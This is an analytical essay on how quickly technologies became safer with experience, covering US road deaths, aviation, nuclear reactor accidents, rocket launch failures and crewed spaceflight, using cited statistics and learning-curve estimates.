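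A technology can become safer per mile and still kill more people each year for decades if travel grows faster than the death rate falls. From 1921 to 1972, travel doubled about every 11 years while deaths per mile took 21 years to halve, so total deaths increased. From 1972 to 1995, travel took 24 years to double and the rate took only 17 to halve, so total deaths fell. Most of the reversal came from slower growth in driving, since the rate's halving time shortened by only four years.

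### A faster fall in France

Other countries have improved faster, at least for a time. French deaths within 30 days of a crash fell by 35% in five years, from 8,170 in 2000 to 5,318 in 2005. The first figure is the road-safety observatory ONISR's count, converted to the 30-day definition, and the second was cited by the deputy Bruno Bourg-Broc. At that pace deaths would halve in about eight years. Over the same five years American deaths rose from 41,945 to 43,510, and deaths per mile fell by only about 5%.

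These French figures are totals, so they don't account for changes in the amount of driving. But for the French rate to have fallen as slowly as the American one, driving would have had to shrink by almost a third in five years, which is hard to believe. Both countries had nearly a century of experience with cars by then. Five years are too few to establish a long-run halving time, but they show that two countries using much the same technology can improve at very different speeds.

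## How quickly did flying become safer?

Flying began as far more dangerous than driving, but its death rate has fallen about twice as fast as driving's. On his first attempt at powered flight, in December 1903, Wilbur Wright stalled and crashed into the sand, according to the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank. In 1908 Thomas Selfridge, flying with Wilbur's brother Orville, became the first passenger to die in an aeroplane crash. The US Air Mail, which the Post Office ran from 1918 to 1927, is one of the earliest services with figures for both deaths and miles flown.

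About one in seven Air Mail pilots (32 of roughly 230) died in crashes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Delivering the Mail Was Once One of the Riskiest Jobs in America*. Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail* reports 35 pilot deaths by 1926, and the Los Angeles Times' *Daredevils Flew by the Seat of Their Pants* (1993) reports 43 deaths among pilots and mechanics.

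In 1919 one Air Mail pilot died for every 97,493 miles flown, according to the US Postal Service. That is about 40 times the death rate per mile on American roads in 1920. Several years later the Air Mail lost one pilot per 1.3 million miles, a thirteenfold improvement. The New Zealand Herald's *Air Mail Service* (1922) reported a full year of flying, 1.75 million miles, without a fatal accident. At the 1919 rate about 18 pilots would have died over that distance, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

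### The first airlines

US airlines had about one fatal accident per million miles in 1928 and 1929, by the Mackinac Center's figures. Time's *AERONAUTICS* used government records for the first half of 1930 to estimate that someone flying 10,000 miles a year might expect to die in the 282nd year on scheduled airlines, or in the 36th on other civil flights, such as lessons and joyrides. Scheduled flying was already about eight times safer per mile. The gap is now much wider. In 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, 321 people died in US civil aviation, none of them in accidents involving a scheduled airline.

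Progress in the 1930s was uneven. Time's *Science* (1940) gives one passenger death per 22 million passenger-miles in 1933, one per 10 million in 1936 and one per 22 million again in 1938. The rate improved to one per 82 million in 1939, but that year had only two fatal crashes, which killed nine passengers, so one more crash would have changed the rate a lot.

Fatal accidents per 100 million aircraft-miles fell from roughly 100 in 1928–29 to 1.5 in 1960 and 0.04 in 2000, with the later two figures coming from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9*. The rate took about five years to halve before 1960 and nearly eight years afterwards. Army training flights improved at a similar pace before the Second World War, from one death per 1,146 hours in the First World War to one per 16,000 in 1939, according to the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945*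 (1945).

The learning exponent, b, was also high. US airlines flew about 140 billion miles between 1960 and 2000. If they had flown about 10 billion before that, their cumulative experience grew fifteenfold while the rate of fatal accidents fell 38-fold, which gives a b of about 1.3. On American roads, b was about 0.49. The airline estimate is rough because there were only 17 fatal accidents in 1960 and three in 2000. Measuring accidents per mile also overstates the airlines' improvement, because their average flight lengthened from 534 miles in 1980 to 658 in 2000. Even together, these problems probably don't account for the whole difference between flying and driving.

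### Which accidents each improvement addressed

Air Mail pilots followed landmarks on the ground and flew blind in fog, according to USPS's *Airmail*. *The Air Mail Fiasco*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how instruments, ground beacons and lighted emergency fields later made night flying routine. Radio-range stations, whose signals let pilots hear whether they were on course, increased from 9 in 1929 to 297 in 1944. These aids made pilots less likely to get lost, lose control or hit a hill in cloud. Yet the passenger death rate was the same in 1938 as in 1933, even though the number of radio-range stations had grown from 94 to 215. Perhaps airlines used the new equipment to fly in worse weather.

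During the 1930s, airliners switched from wood and fabric to metal airframes whose skin carries part of the load. Metal doesn't rot or come unglued, but repeated loading can crack it, a problem called fatigue. Pressurised cabins made fatigue more dangerous, because the fuselage swells and relaxes on every flight. In the early 1950s two De Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. Investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the rectangular windows and started cracks there, and airliner windows have had rounded corners ever since. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) notes that pressurisation tests had missed the weakness because they didn't reproduce real conditions closely enough.

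Later equipment was designed to prevent crashes of aircraft that were working properly. A ground-proximity warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft is flying towards the ground. Collision-avoidance equipment directs one crew to climb and the other to descend, to prevent mid-air collisions like the one over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Both kinds of accident still happen. In 2025, a single flight into terrain accounted for more than 10% of deaths on scheduled flights, and mid-air collisions for nearly 15%, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation.

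In 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel while its crew was preoccupied with a landing-gear indicator. According to PlaneFYI's *How Aviation Became the Safest Form of Transport*, junior officers on many flights of that period noticed errors but did not challenge the captain. Crew resource management trains junior officers to speak up and captains to share out the work.

It is hard to say how much each of these steps contributed. Barnett suggests that technology, training and the work of regulators and investigators all helped, but MIT News notes that his latest paper concentrates on measuring the results rather than explaining them.

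### Half a century of steady improvement

Barnett's worldwide series counts passenger deaths per boarding, including deaths from deliberate attacks:

| Period | Boardings per death | Halving time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 9 years |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 13 years |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 9 years |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 6 years |
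| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 9 years |

The risk fell 39-fold in the 47.5 years between the midpoints of the first and last periods, so it halved about every nine years. Jetliners were already a mature technology when the series began. The Boeing 737 entered service in 1968, and airlines still fly later versions of it. The improvement did not slow down soon after 1990, although a forecaster that year might reasonably have expected it to.

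The death rate appears to have fallen even faster in figures from Hayes, a safety director at the aviation-data firm Cirium. He gives one passenger death per 1.8 million passengers in the 1990s and one per 27 million in 2020–24, which means the rate halved about every seven years. Unlike Barnett's, his last period leaves out 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

In the United States, airline accidents became less frequent and less likely to be fatal. According to AVweb's *NTSB*, a summary of figures from the national accident investigators, airline accidents per flight hour fell by 28% between 1983–2000 and 2001–17, and the share that killed someone on board fell from 12.5% to 4.1%. Together these changes cut the fatal accident rate by about three-quarters.

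Flying is still much riskier in some countries than in others. Barnett sorts countries into three groups by their safety records. In 2018–22 the death risk in each of the two safer groups was about one in 80 million boardings. In the third group it was about one in 2.2 million, 36.5 times the risk in the first group and a level the world as a whole had reached by about 2000. Risk in the third group has also roughly halved, so it is falling at a similar pace from a much higher level.

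### Was 2025 a break in the trend?

More people died in 2025 than in 2024, according to both ICAO and the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026):

| Measure | ICAO, 2024 | ICAO, 2025 | IATA, 2024 | IATA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 95 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| Accidents per million flights | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Deaths | 296 | 387 | 244 | 394 |

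ICAO and IATA disagree even about whether fatal accidents became rarer. ICAO's figures cover only scheduled flights, while IATA's also include charter and cargo flights. IATA also counts an event as an accident if the damage exceeds a threshold of at most $1 million, which it has not raised with inflation since 2005. Less serious damage now meets that threshold, so the long-run fall in IATA's accident rate understates the improvement.

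One crash accounted for 67% of the deaths in ICAO's total. On 12 June, an Air India Boeing 787 lost power after taking off from Ahmedabad, and 260 people died, including 19 on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

If Barnett's rate had kept halving every nine years after 2018–22, about one passenger in 20 million would have died in 2025, or roughly 250 of the nearly 5 billion who flew. ICAO counted 387 deaths that year, well above the projection, but ICAO (2025) counted only 72 in 2023, and the average for 2023 to 2025 was 252 a year. The comparison is approximate because ICAO also counts crew and people on the ground, but it gives no sign that the trend has changed.

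IATA's five-year averages suggest slower improvement. The rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, a pace at which it would halve about every 13 years. But the later figure is based on only about 30 accidents.

### Why aviation learns from its accidents

Airliners carry recorders that preserve flight data and cockpit sound through a crash. International rules require states to investigate accidents, and investigators look for causes that others can correct. Pilots can also report near misses confidentially. In the United States, these reports go to NASA, which removes the names and cannot punish anyone. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they can reveal a danger before anyone dies from it.

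For accidents between 2019 and 2023, IATA found that states had completed only 63% of investigation reports as the rules require. Africa had the lowest completion rate, at 19%, and the highest accident rate. But the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet states, had the highest completion rate, at 81%, and the second-highest accident rate, so completing reports does not by itself make a region safe. Regions also learn from one another's accidents, because a few manufacturers supply most of the world's airliners and a fault found in one country can lead to repairs everywhere.

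Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues that this learning works only because airliners change slowly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires safety-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing one system for that long would take more than 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and multiply their probabilities of failure. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

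The parts may not fail independently, though, and the tests may not match real conditions. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. Engineers still argue about which birds, and how many, to fire into an engine when testing it. Downer concludes that such calculations can't justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Yet most airliners have proved about as reliable as the calculations predicted.

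Downer's explanation is that the FAA in practice relies on the service record of earlier aircraft, which is a good guide to a new airliner's reliability because the designs are so similar. Manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Stable designs also keep past investigations useful, since many lessons concern one detail, such as how a certain pattern of rivets cracks in salty air. If he is right, AI developers could copy aviation's use of recorders and investigators and still learn more slowly than aviation did, because much of what they learned from one system might not apply to the next.

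Downer tests this explanation with Concorde, an airliner whose supersonic design broke radically with earlier ones. It had one fatal crash, in 2000, but made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years, so he judges it at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jets. Concorde was probably more dangerous, but one crash is too little evidence to show by how much. US airlines in 1990 had one fatal accident per 1.3 million departures, and at that rate 50,000 flights would have had only about a 4% chance of including a fatal crash.

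The 737 MAX is a harder case for Downer's argument. It was a revision of one of the most heavily used airliners in history, but two of them crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, new software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Downer had acknowledged before the crashes that even a modest change to a proven design can be fatal.

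## Did nuclear reactors become safer with experience?

Accidents costing at least $20 million became several times rarer per reactor between 1970 and about 1990, but it's unclear from the record whether they have become rarer since. A few very large accidents account for most of the damage, which makes the average harm much harder to estimate than for cars or aircraft.

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction, which operators slow down by pushing control rods into the core. After the chain reaction stops, the fuel still gives off "decay heat", which can melt the core if nothing cools it. Serious accidents therefore begin with a runaway chain reaction or a loss of cooling.

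### Four prototype accidents

In December 1952, operators at NRX, a research reactor at Chalk River in Ontario, lost control of the chain reaction when several shut-off rods failed to drop into the core. The power surge wrecked much of the fuel. Canadian designers afterwards kept a reactor's shutdown system separate from the equipment that controls it during normal operation.

The core of EBR-I, an experimental reactor in Idaho, partly melted during a test in November 1955. Its fuel rods bent inwards as they heated up, which sped up the reaction and heated them further. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) says this accident led to a rule that any reactor producing power must have a negative power coefficient, so that a rise in power slows the reaction. It traces a second principle, that there should be several barriers between the fuel and the outside air,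 to the Windscale fire of October 1957. Windscale made plutonium for British nuclear weapons, and fans blew cooling air through the core and straight up a chimney. When the fuel caught fire, the chimney's filters were the only barrier to the smoke.

An accident at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, killed all three men on duty in January 1961. One of them had lifted the central control rod too far by hand, and withdrawing that rod alone was enough to start a runaway reaction. Designers now have to show that a reactor will stay shut down even with its most powerful rod stuck fully out.

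None of these was a commercial power reactor, so many counts of core melts leave them out. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018), for example, excludes military and experimental reactors. Excluding them is reasonable for estimating the risk of today's power stations, but it hides some of what the industry learned in its first decade.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

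*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) points out that every major reactor accident had a forerunner. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Believing that the reactor held too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. A valve of the same kind had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made the same mistake but found the open valve in time, and no warning about the incident reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

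Afterwards, operators began to train on full copies of their own control rooms. Plants also received new emergency instructions and individual risk studies, and American utilities set up a body to inspect one another.

The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in April 1986, had a positive power coefficient at low power, so it broke the rule from EBR-I three decades earlier. Its control rods also had graphite tips that briefly sped up the reaction as the rods went in. Soviet engineers observed this effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 but did not correct it. When the Chernobyl crew pressed the shutdown button after a badly run test, the rods made the power surge worse.

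Western utilities saw little in Chernobyl that applied to them. Wilkie's *Europeans Focus on Environment* reports that within a day of the news, the chairman of Britain's electricity generating board said the accident held no technical lessons, because only the Soviet Union used that type of reactor. But Jan Beyea, who served on an American committee that studied Fukushima, says in Physics Today's *What can Chernobyl teach us* that the West did not absorb Chernobyl's lessons until 2011.

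In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The reactors shut down as designed, but a tsunami then flooded the backup power supply, and decay heat melted three cores. A storm had flooded safety equipment at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, so the industry knew that water could disable several systems at once. At the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, one of four outside power lines survived, and the crew prevented core damage. Designers now aim to build reactors that can remove decay heat for long periods without grid power.

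Someone in the industry had already encountered each of these dangers. The number of reactor-years therefore overstates how much experience any one crew could draw on.

### How often costly accidents happen

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014. They defined an accident as any unintended event at a nuclear energy facility, from uranium mines to power stations, that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. Each accident's cost includes property damage, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, in 2013 dollars, plus $6 million for each death. Because small accidents often go unreported, the main analysis uses only the roughly 100 that cost more than $20 million.

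They modelled the yearly number of these accidents with a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a period when the average rate is known:

accidents in year t ~ Poisson(λₜ × vₜ), with λₜ = exp(β₀ + β₁(t − t₀)).

Here vₜ is the number of reactors operating in year t, λₜ is the accident rate per reactor per year, and β₁ sets how fast the rate changes from the starting year t₀. Their estimates give these rates:

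| Period of the fitted trend | Rate at the start | Rate at the end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2014 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 14 years |
| 1970–1986 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 29 years |
| 1986–2014 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 46 years |

The single trend from 1970 to 2014 implies faster improvement than on American roads. But two separate trends, divided at Chernobyl, fit the data somewhat better, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Neither trend is statistically significant on its own, so most of the improvement appears as one drop of nearly 60% around 1986. Wheatley and his co-authors chose the dividing line after looking at the data, which makes the drop look more clear-cut than it may have been. Chernobyl may not have caused the drop, because changes that followed Three Mile Island took years to install and may have started to improve safety at about the same time.

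They estimated a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 for 2015 and expected it to stay there, though the average for 1990–2014 was slightly higher, at 0.0034. In the published version of the paper, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) put the rate at about 0.003, or just over one accident a year worldwide.

Learning may have continued after 1986. The fitted rate has fallen by 1.5% a year since then, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with a rate that halves every 13 years and with one that rises slowly.

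Rose and Sweeting found even less evidence of learning. They found no significant trend in 16 power-reactor events from a list in the Guardian. In Sovacool's earlier, longer list, the event rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, while cumulative experience grew from 96 to 14,704 reactor-years. That gives a learning exponent, b, of only about 0.2, compared with 0.49 for American driving and roughly 1.3 for US airlines.

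Poor records weaken all these estimates. Member states report significant events to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the reports stay public for only 12 months, so researchers rely on press and academic sources. In the data of Wheatley and colleagues, North America had three times as many costly accidents per reactor-year as Western Europe between 1980 and 2014. Rose and Sweeting found a similar excess in the United States and could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or just better records of them. If the share of accidents that were reported rose over time, the data would understate the improvement, as in other early records.

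### How much the accidents cost

Among costly accidents, the median cost fell from $283 million for the 44 before 1980 to $77 million for the 59 after. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety improved and that more small events entered the record. Better reporting alone would have raised the accident rate, but the rate fell, so improved safety probably explains at least part of the drop in cost.

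The costs after 1980 also followed a Pareto distribution, in which very large events are much less rare than in a bell curve:

share of accidents costing more than x = (x ÷ $20 million)^(−0.55).

With an exponent of 0.55, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. About 8% of accidents above the $20 million threshold should exceed $2 billion, and about 2% should exceed $20 billion. If one accident a year passes the threshold, one costing more than $20 billion should happen roughly every 45 years. That interval would be about 32 years with an exponent of 0.5 and 63 years with 0.6. The formula matches the period after 1980 fairly well. For the 59 accidents in that period, it predicts 4.7 above $2 billion and 1.3 above $20 billion, and the actual numbers were four and two.

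An exponent below 1 has an awkward consequence, which is that the average cost is mathematically infinite. In practice it depends on the largest accident that could happen, which the record cannot show:

| Largest possible accident | Average cost of one accident |
|---|---|
| As costly as Fukushima | $1.5 billion |
| 10 times as costly | $5.4 billion |
| 100 times as costly | $20 billion |

Wheatley and colleagues conclude that the tail of the distribution became much heavier after 1980, as moderate accidents grew rarer and extreme ones more frequent. Their evidence for the increase in extreme accidents is weak. On their list, seven of the 44 earlier accidents cost more than $2 billion, compared with four of the 59 later ones. None of the earlier accidents cost more than $20 billion and two of the later ones did, but the world's power reactors had run for only about 2,000 reactor-years by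 1980, compared with nearly 14,000 afterward. At the later rate, one would expect only 0.3 such accidents before 1980, so the risk of one per reactor-year may not have changed.

They also argue that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", events too large to belong to the same distribution as the rest, perhaps because a failure grows uncontrollably past some point. Four radiation releases, at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, stand apart from the others in size. But *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) reports that the evidence weakens from p = 0.01 to p = 0.06 when the test covers the 20 largest releases instead of the 15 largest.

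Dollar costs are uncertain. The 2015 paper put Fukushima at $166 billion, nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents, and Chernobyl at $32 billion. A year later, the same researchers put Chernobyl at $259 billion and raised Three Mile Island from $2.8 billion to $11 billion, according to *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016). These revisions make Chernobyl the most costly accident and reduce Fukushima's share to only about a third of the total. The two accidents together still account for more than 80% of the damage, so the conclusion that a few disasters dominate still holds.

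Cost also depends on where an accident happens. In the original data, Fukushima cost sixty times as much as Three Mile Island, although Wheatley and Sornette say Fukushima released less radiation. Dollar figures also barely capture some harms, such as the stigma and discrimination that many Chernobyl evacuees faced. Deborah Oughton of the Norwegian University of Life Sciences (2026) counts the scale of the social consequences among that accident's main lessons.

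The official alternative, the International Nuclear Event Scale, doesn't measure accidents by their cost, but only 72 of the 174 accidents have a score. The scale also runs only from 1 to 7, and Fukushima would need a score between 10 and 11 to match its cost.

### How often cores melt

Engineers use probabilistic safety assessment to estimate the chance of a core melt before one happens. They list the events that could start an accident, trace how equipment and people might then fail, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results for the paths that end in a core melt. The assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 starting events and is over 10,000 pages long. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

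Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts at power stations in 14,766 reactor-years up to 2011, or about one in 3,700. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. They treated the three Fukushima reactors as one accident because the same tsunami struck all of them. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues counted them separately but left out a 1967 British accident, which gives five core melts in 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 3,000. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on military and civil nuclear accidents, counts 11 in 14,400, or one in 1,300.

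If the 1975 estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years had applied to every power reactor in the world, the chance of four or more core melts by 2011 would have been below 1%. But the study examined American reactors, which had one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one melt in that many reactor-years was about 17%, so the American record alone does not refute the estimate.

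Defenders of safety assessment say that such comparisons ignore its limits. Many assessments cover only normal operation or only faults that start inside the plant, so they deliberately exclude tsunamis. They are also more reliable for comparing two designs than for estimating overall risk. Both points are fair, but governments and companies do use the figures as estimates of overall risk. The models also have gaps within their intended scope. About 30% of the significant near-accidents at US plants between 2000 and 2010 followed paths that the regulator's models had not captured.

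Another objection is that old accidents are no evidence of today's risk, because operators fix each fault they discover and no plant that had an accident still exists in the same form. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette answer that insurers price risks for clients who also learn, and still find stable patterns. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues add that most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar dangers. These replies justify pooling the data, but they don't show that repairs left the accident rate unchanged.

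Near-accidents can help here because they are much more common than accidents. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), the US regulator has studied them systematically since 1979. For each one, analysts estimate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimate of the core-melt rate. For example, two events with a 1 in 100 chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, would give a rate of 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year.

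The US regulator used this method to estimate one core melt per 430 reactor-years for 1969–79. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimate one per 17,000 for the years since 1980, and describe a fall of about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. This is the strongest evidence that reactors became safer, and it suggests far more learning than the lists of accidents do. But it is partly circular, because the probabilities come from the same kind of safety assessment that the method is meant to check. The researchers also warn that their estimate may miss rare events beyond what a plant was designed to withstand, such as the Fukushima tsunami.

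Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) had proposed another way to combine the two kinds of evidence. They estimated the core-melt rate from the accident record and near misses, then used Bayes' theorem to adjust that estimate. In the adjustment, they treated the 1975 study as one expert's opinion and allowed for its critics' doubts.

In the most recent work, *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) used a much larger database of near-accidents and attributed 95% of the risk to exogenous factors, those originating outside the system. They calculate that new designs focused on these factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one per 300 years of worldwide operation. This projection is for reactors not yet built and provides little evidence about existing ones.

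### Deaths and costs per unit of electricity

Rose and Sweeting's national figures add up to about 77,500 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity by the end of 2015. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, or 0.0004 deaths per TWh. UN agencies and the affected governments projected in 2005 that its radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people, and Japanese authorities link more than 2,000 deaths to the upheaval after Fukushima, mainly the evacuation. Including these deaths raises the rate to about 0.08 per TWh. Some projections for the whole of Europe reach 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl, which would still give less than one death per TWh. Estimates for coal are around 25 deaths per TWh, mostly from air pollution.

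Nearly all the nuclear deaths in this calculation come from two accidents, so they can't show a learning curve.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues put the expected cost of accidents at about 0.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, several times lower than the external costs of fossil fuels. They assume one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, at an average cost of $100 billion. At the historical rate of one per 3,000 reactor-years, the cost would be about 0.3 cents.

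## Did rockets and crewed spacecraft become safer with experience?

Rockets fail much less often than they did in the first years of spaceflight, but each new type still starts with a high failure rate. Crewed spacecraft have flown so rarely that even the Space Shuttle's complete flight record leaves its average risk uncertain by a factor of about thirty.

### Launch failures since 1957

More than half of the 52 attempts to reach orbit between 1957 and 1959 failed. The failure rate dropped to about 13% in the 1960s, 5% in the 1970s and 3% in the 1980s, then stayed between 3% and 5% for the next three decades. *Satellite statistics*, a running log on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's site Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 403 failures in 7,390 attempts to reach orbit up to late September 2026, or 5.5%. The year with the most failures is still 1958, with 19.

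Other analysts define failure more broadly. *An Assessment of Launch Failures from 1989* (Dinkel and Hark, 2017) includes launches that ended a spacecraft's mission or shortened its life by leaving it in the wrong orbit. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports more failures up to 1999 than McDowell does up to 2023, so its definition must be broader too.

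| Period | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–99 | 4,378 | 390 | 8.9% | Benjamin and colleagues |
| 1989–October 2017 | 2,309 | 142 | 6.1% | Dinkel and Hark |
| 1957–2023 | 6,572 | 384 | 5.8% | Jonathan's Space Pages |
| 2024 | 263 | 5 | 1.9% | Jonathan's Space Pages |
| 2025 | 329 | 8 | 2.4% | Jonathan's Space Pages |
| 2026, to late September | 226 | 6 | 2.7% | Jonathan's Space Pages |

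The failure rate since the start of 2024 is 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 3.6%, so the recent improvement is unlikely to be luck. In 2017, Dinkel and Hark forecast a higher rate of 1 in 17 for 2025 and no better than 1 in 25 by 2030. They defined failure more broadly, but that explains only part of their error. Seradata's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025), which also counts launches into the wrong orbit, gives 8 failures in 259 attempts for 2024, or 1 in 32.

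One type of rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9, accounts for much of the improvement. It made 165 of the 329 launches in 2025, according to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*. American rockets failed to reach orbit twice that year, so Falcon 9 failed at most twice, a rate of 1.2% or less. The other 164 launches included six to eight failures, a rate of 3.7% to 4.9%, which is no better than in earlier decades. The world's failure rate can therefore fall when operators launch a reliable rocket more often, even if no rocket has improved.

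### Each new rocket starts again

*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) examined the first two flights of new American rocket models since 1980. Of 151 launches, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10, and first and second flights failed at similar rates. The failure rate for entirely new rockets is probably higher, since the sample includes only developers with at least five earlier successful launches, and many of the "new" models were older rockets with a different engine, upper stage or set of boosters.

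They also estimated the risk of failure for an imaginary new rocket from the records of its parts. Upper-stage engines failed about 2% of the time on these early flights, so two of them contribute about 4%. Adding the other engines, the electronics, the separation systems and the steering brings the total to 13%, or about 1 in 7. The estimate falls to 1 in 14 if the first flight succeeds, and to 1 in 75 after ten successes. Only part of this fall reflects learning. Ten successes in a row are also evidence that the design was sound from the start, so the estimate would drop even if the engineers had changed nothing.

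Older rockets started from a much worse position. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves to the early flights of three rocket families and to later estimates of the Shuttle's risk:

| Vehicle | Fitted risk of loss at the start | After 100 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | 72% | 12% |
| Atlas | 43% | 7% |
| Delta | 36% | 6% |
| Space Shuttle | 13% | 2% |

In all four curves, the failure rate halves about every 40 flights. After its early flights, the Molniya and Soyuz family improved much more slowly. A separate curve for its later record shows the failure rate falling from about 7% to 2% over some 1,500 flights, halving about every 770. A forecaster who extrapolated the early halving time would have expected near-perfect rockets within a few hundred launches.

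A new design can benefit from some of this experience. Delta grew out of the Thor rocket, which failed in five of its first ten launches. Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, so it started with fewer hidden faults.

Experience with one rocket may carry over only a little to the next, even within one company. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, reached orbit on its fourth attempt (*Approaches to lowering the cost of large space telescopes*, 2023). A prediction quoted in Scientific American's *Rocket Launches Are Actually Surprisingly Successful* gave a then-new version of Falcon 9 about a 90% chance of success, compared with 98% for the established Delta 2 and Soyuz-FG. By 2025, Falcon 9 succeeded at least 98.8% of the time. Starship, its much larger successor, made five test flights that year, according to Starlust's *2025 marked a record-breaking year for global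 space launches*, but three of them were unsuccessful, according to Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends*.

Three failures in five flights are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The comparison with Falcon 9's commercial launches is also not quite fair, because SpaceX flies Starship as an experiment and expects to lose some vehicles. The number of failures depends on the definition of failure. McDowell's log has only two American failures for 2025, so at least one of the three unsuccessful Starship tests must appear there as having reached orbit or come close.

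Many new rockets work the first time. New Glenn, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A reached orbit on their first flights in 2025, according to *12 times rockets and spacecraft crashed and burned in 2025*. But Spectrum, built by the German company Isar, failed shortly after lift-off, according to Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*.

Frequent redesign can completely hide learning, and developers replace AI models even faster than engineers redesign rockets. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) found 52 launch-vehicle errors in 795 American flights from 1980 to 2015. Design errors and process errors, such as faulty assembly, occurred at a roughly constant rate. Go and colleagues think the most likely reason is that engineers kept changing the rockets, so later flights were in effect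 testing different machines.

Regulators already allow for engineers' growing experience when they choose a reference class. According to The Space Review, they judge a new rocket by the first flights of new vehicles since 1980, because using the earliest launches would ignore everything engineers have learned since. The FAA's draft circular *Probability of Failure Analysis* bases the risk of vehicles with fewer than two flights on that of other vehicles developed and launched "in similar circumstances", though it is hard to decide which circumstances are similar.

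### Deaths on Soyuz and the Shuttle

Four cosmonauts have died on the Soyuz spacecraft, which has carried crews since 1967. Vladimir Komarov died on its first crewed flight when his parachute failed, and a crew of three died in 1971 when a valve opened and let the air out of their cabin. NASA's Space Shuttle, a reusable spaceplane, flew from 1981 to 2011. Seven people died on Challenger in 1986 and seven on Columbia in 2003.

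In the next table, someone who flies three times fills three seats. The Soyuz flights and both numbers of seats are approximate.

| | Soyuz | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed flights | about 150 | 135 |
| Fatal flights | 2 | 2 |
| Deaths | 4 | 14 |
| Seats flown | about 400 | about 850 |
| Deaths per 100 seats | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Fatal flights per 100 flights | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 95% interval for the risk per flight | 1 in 620 to 1 in 21 | 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 |

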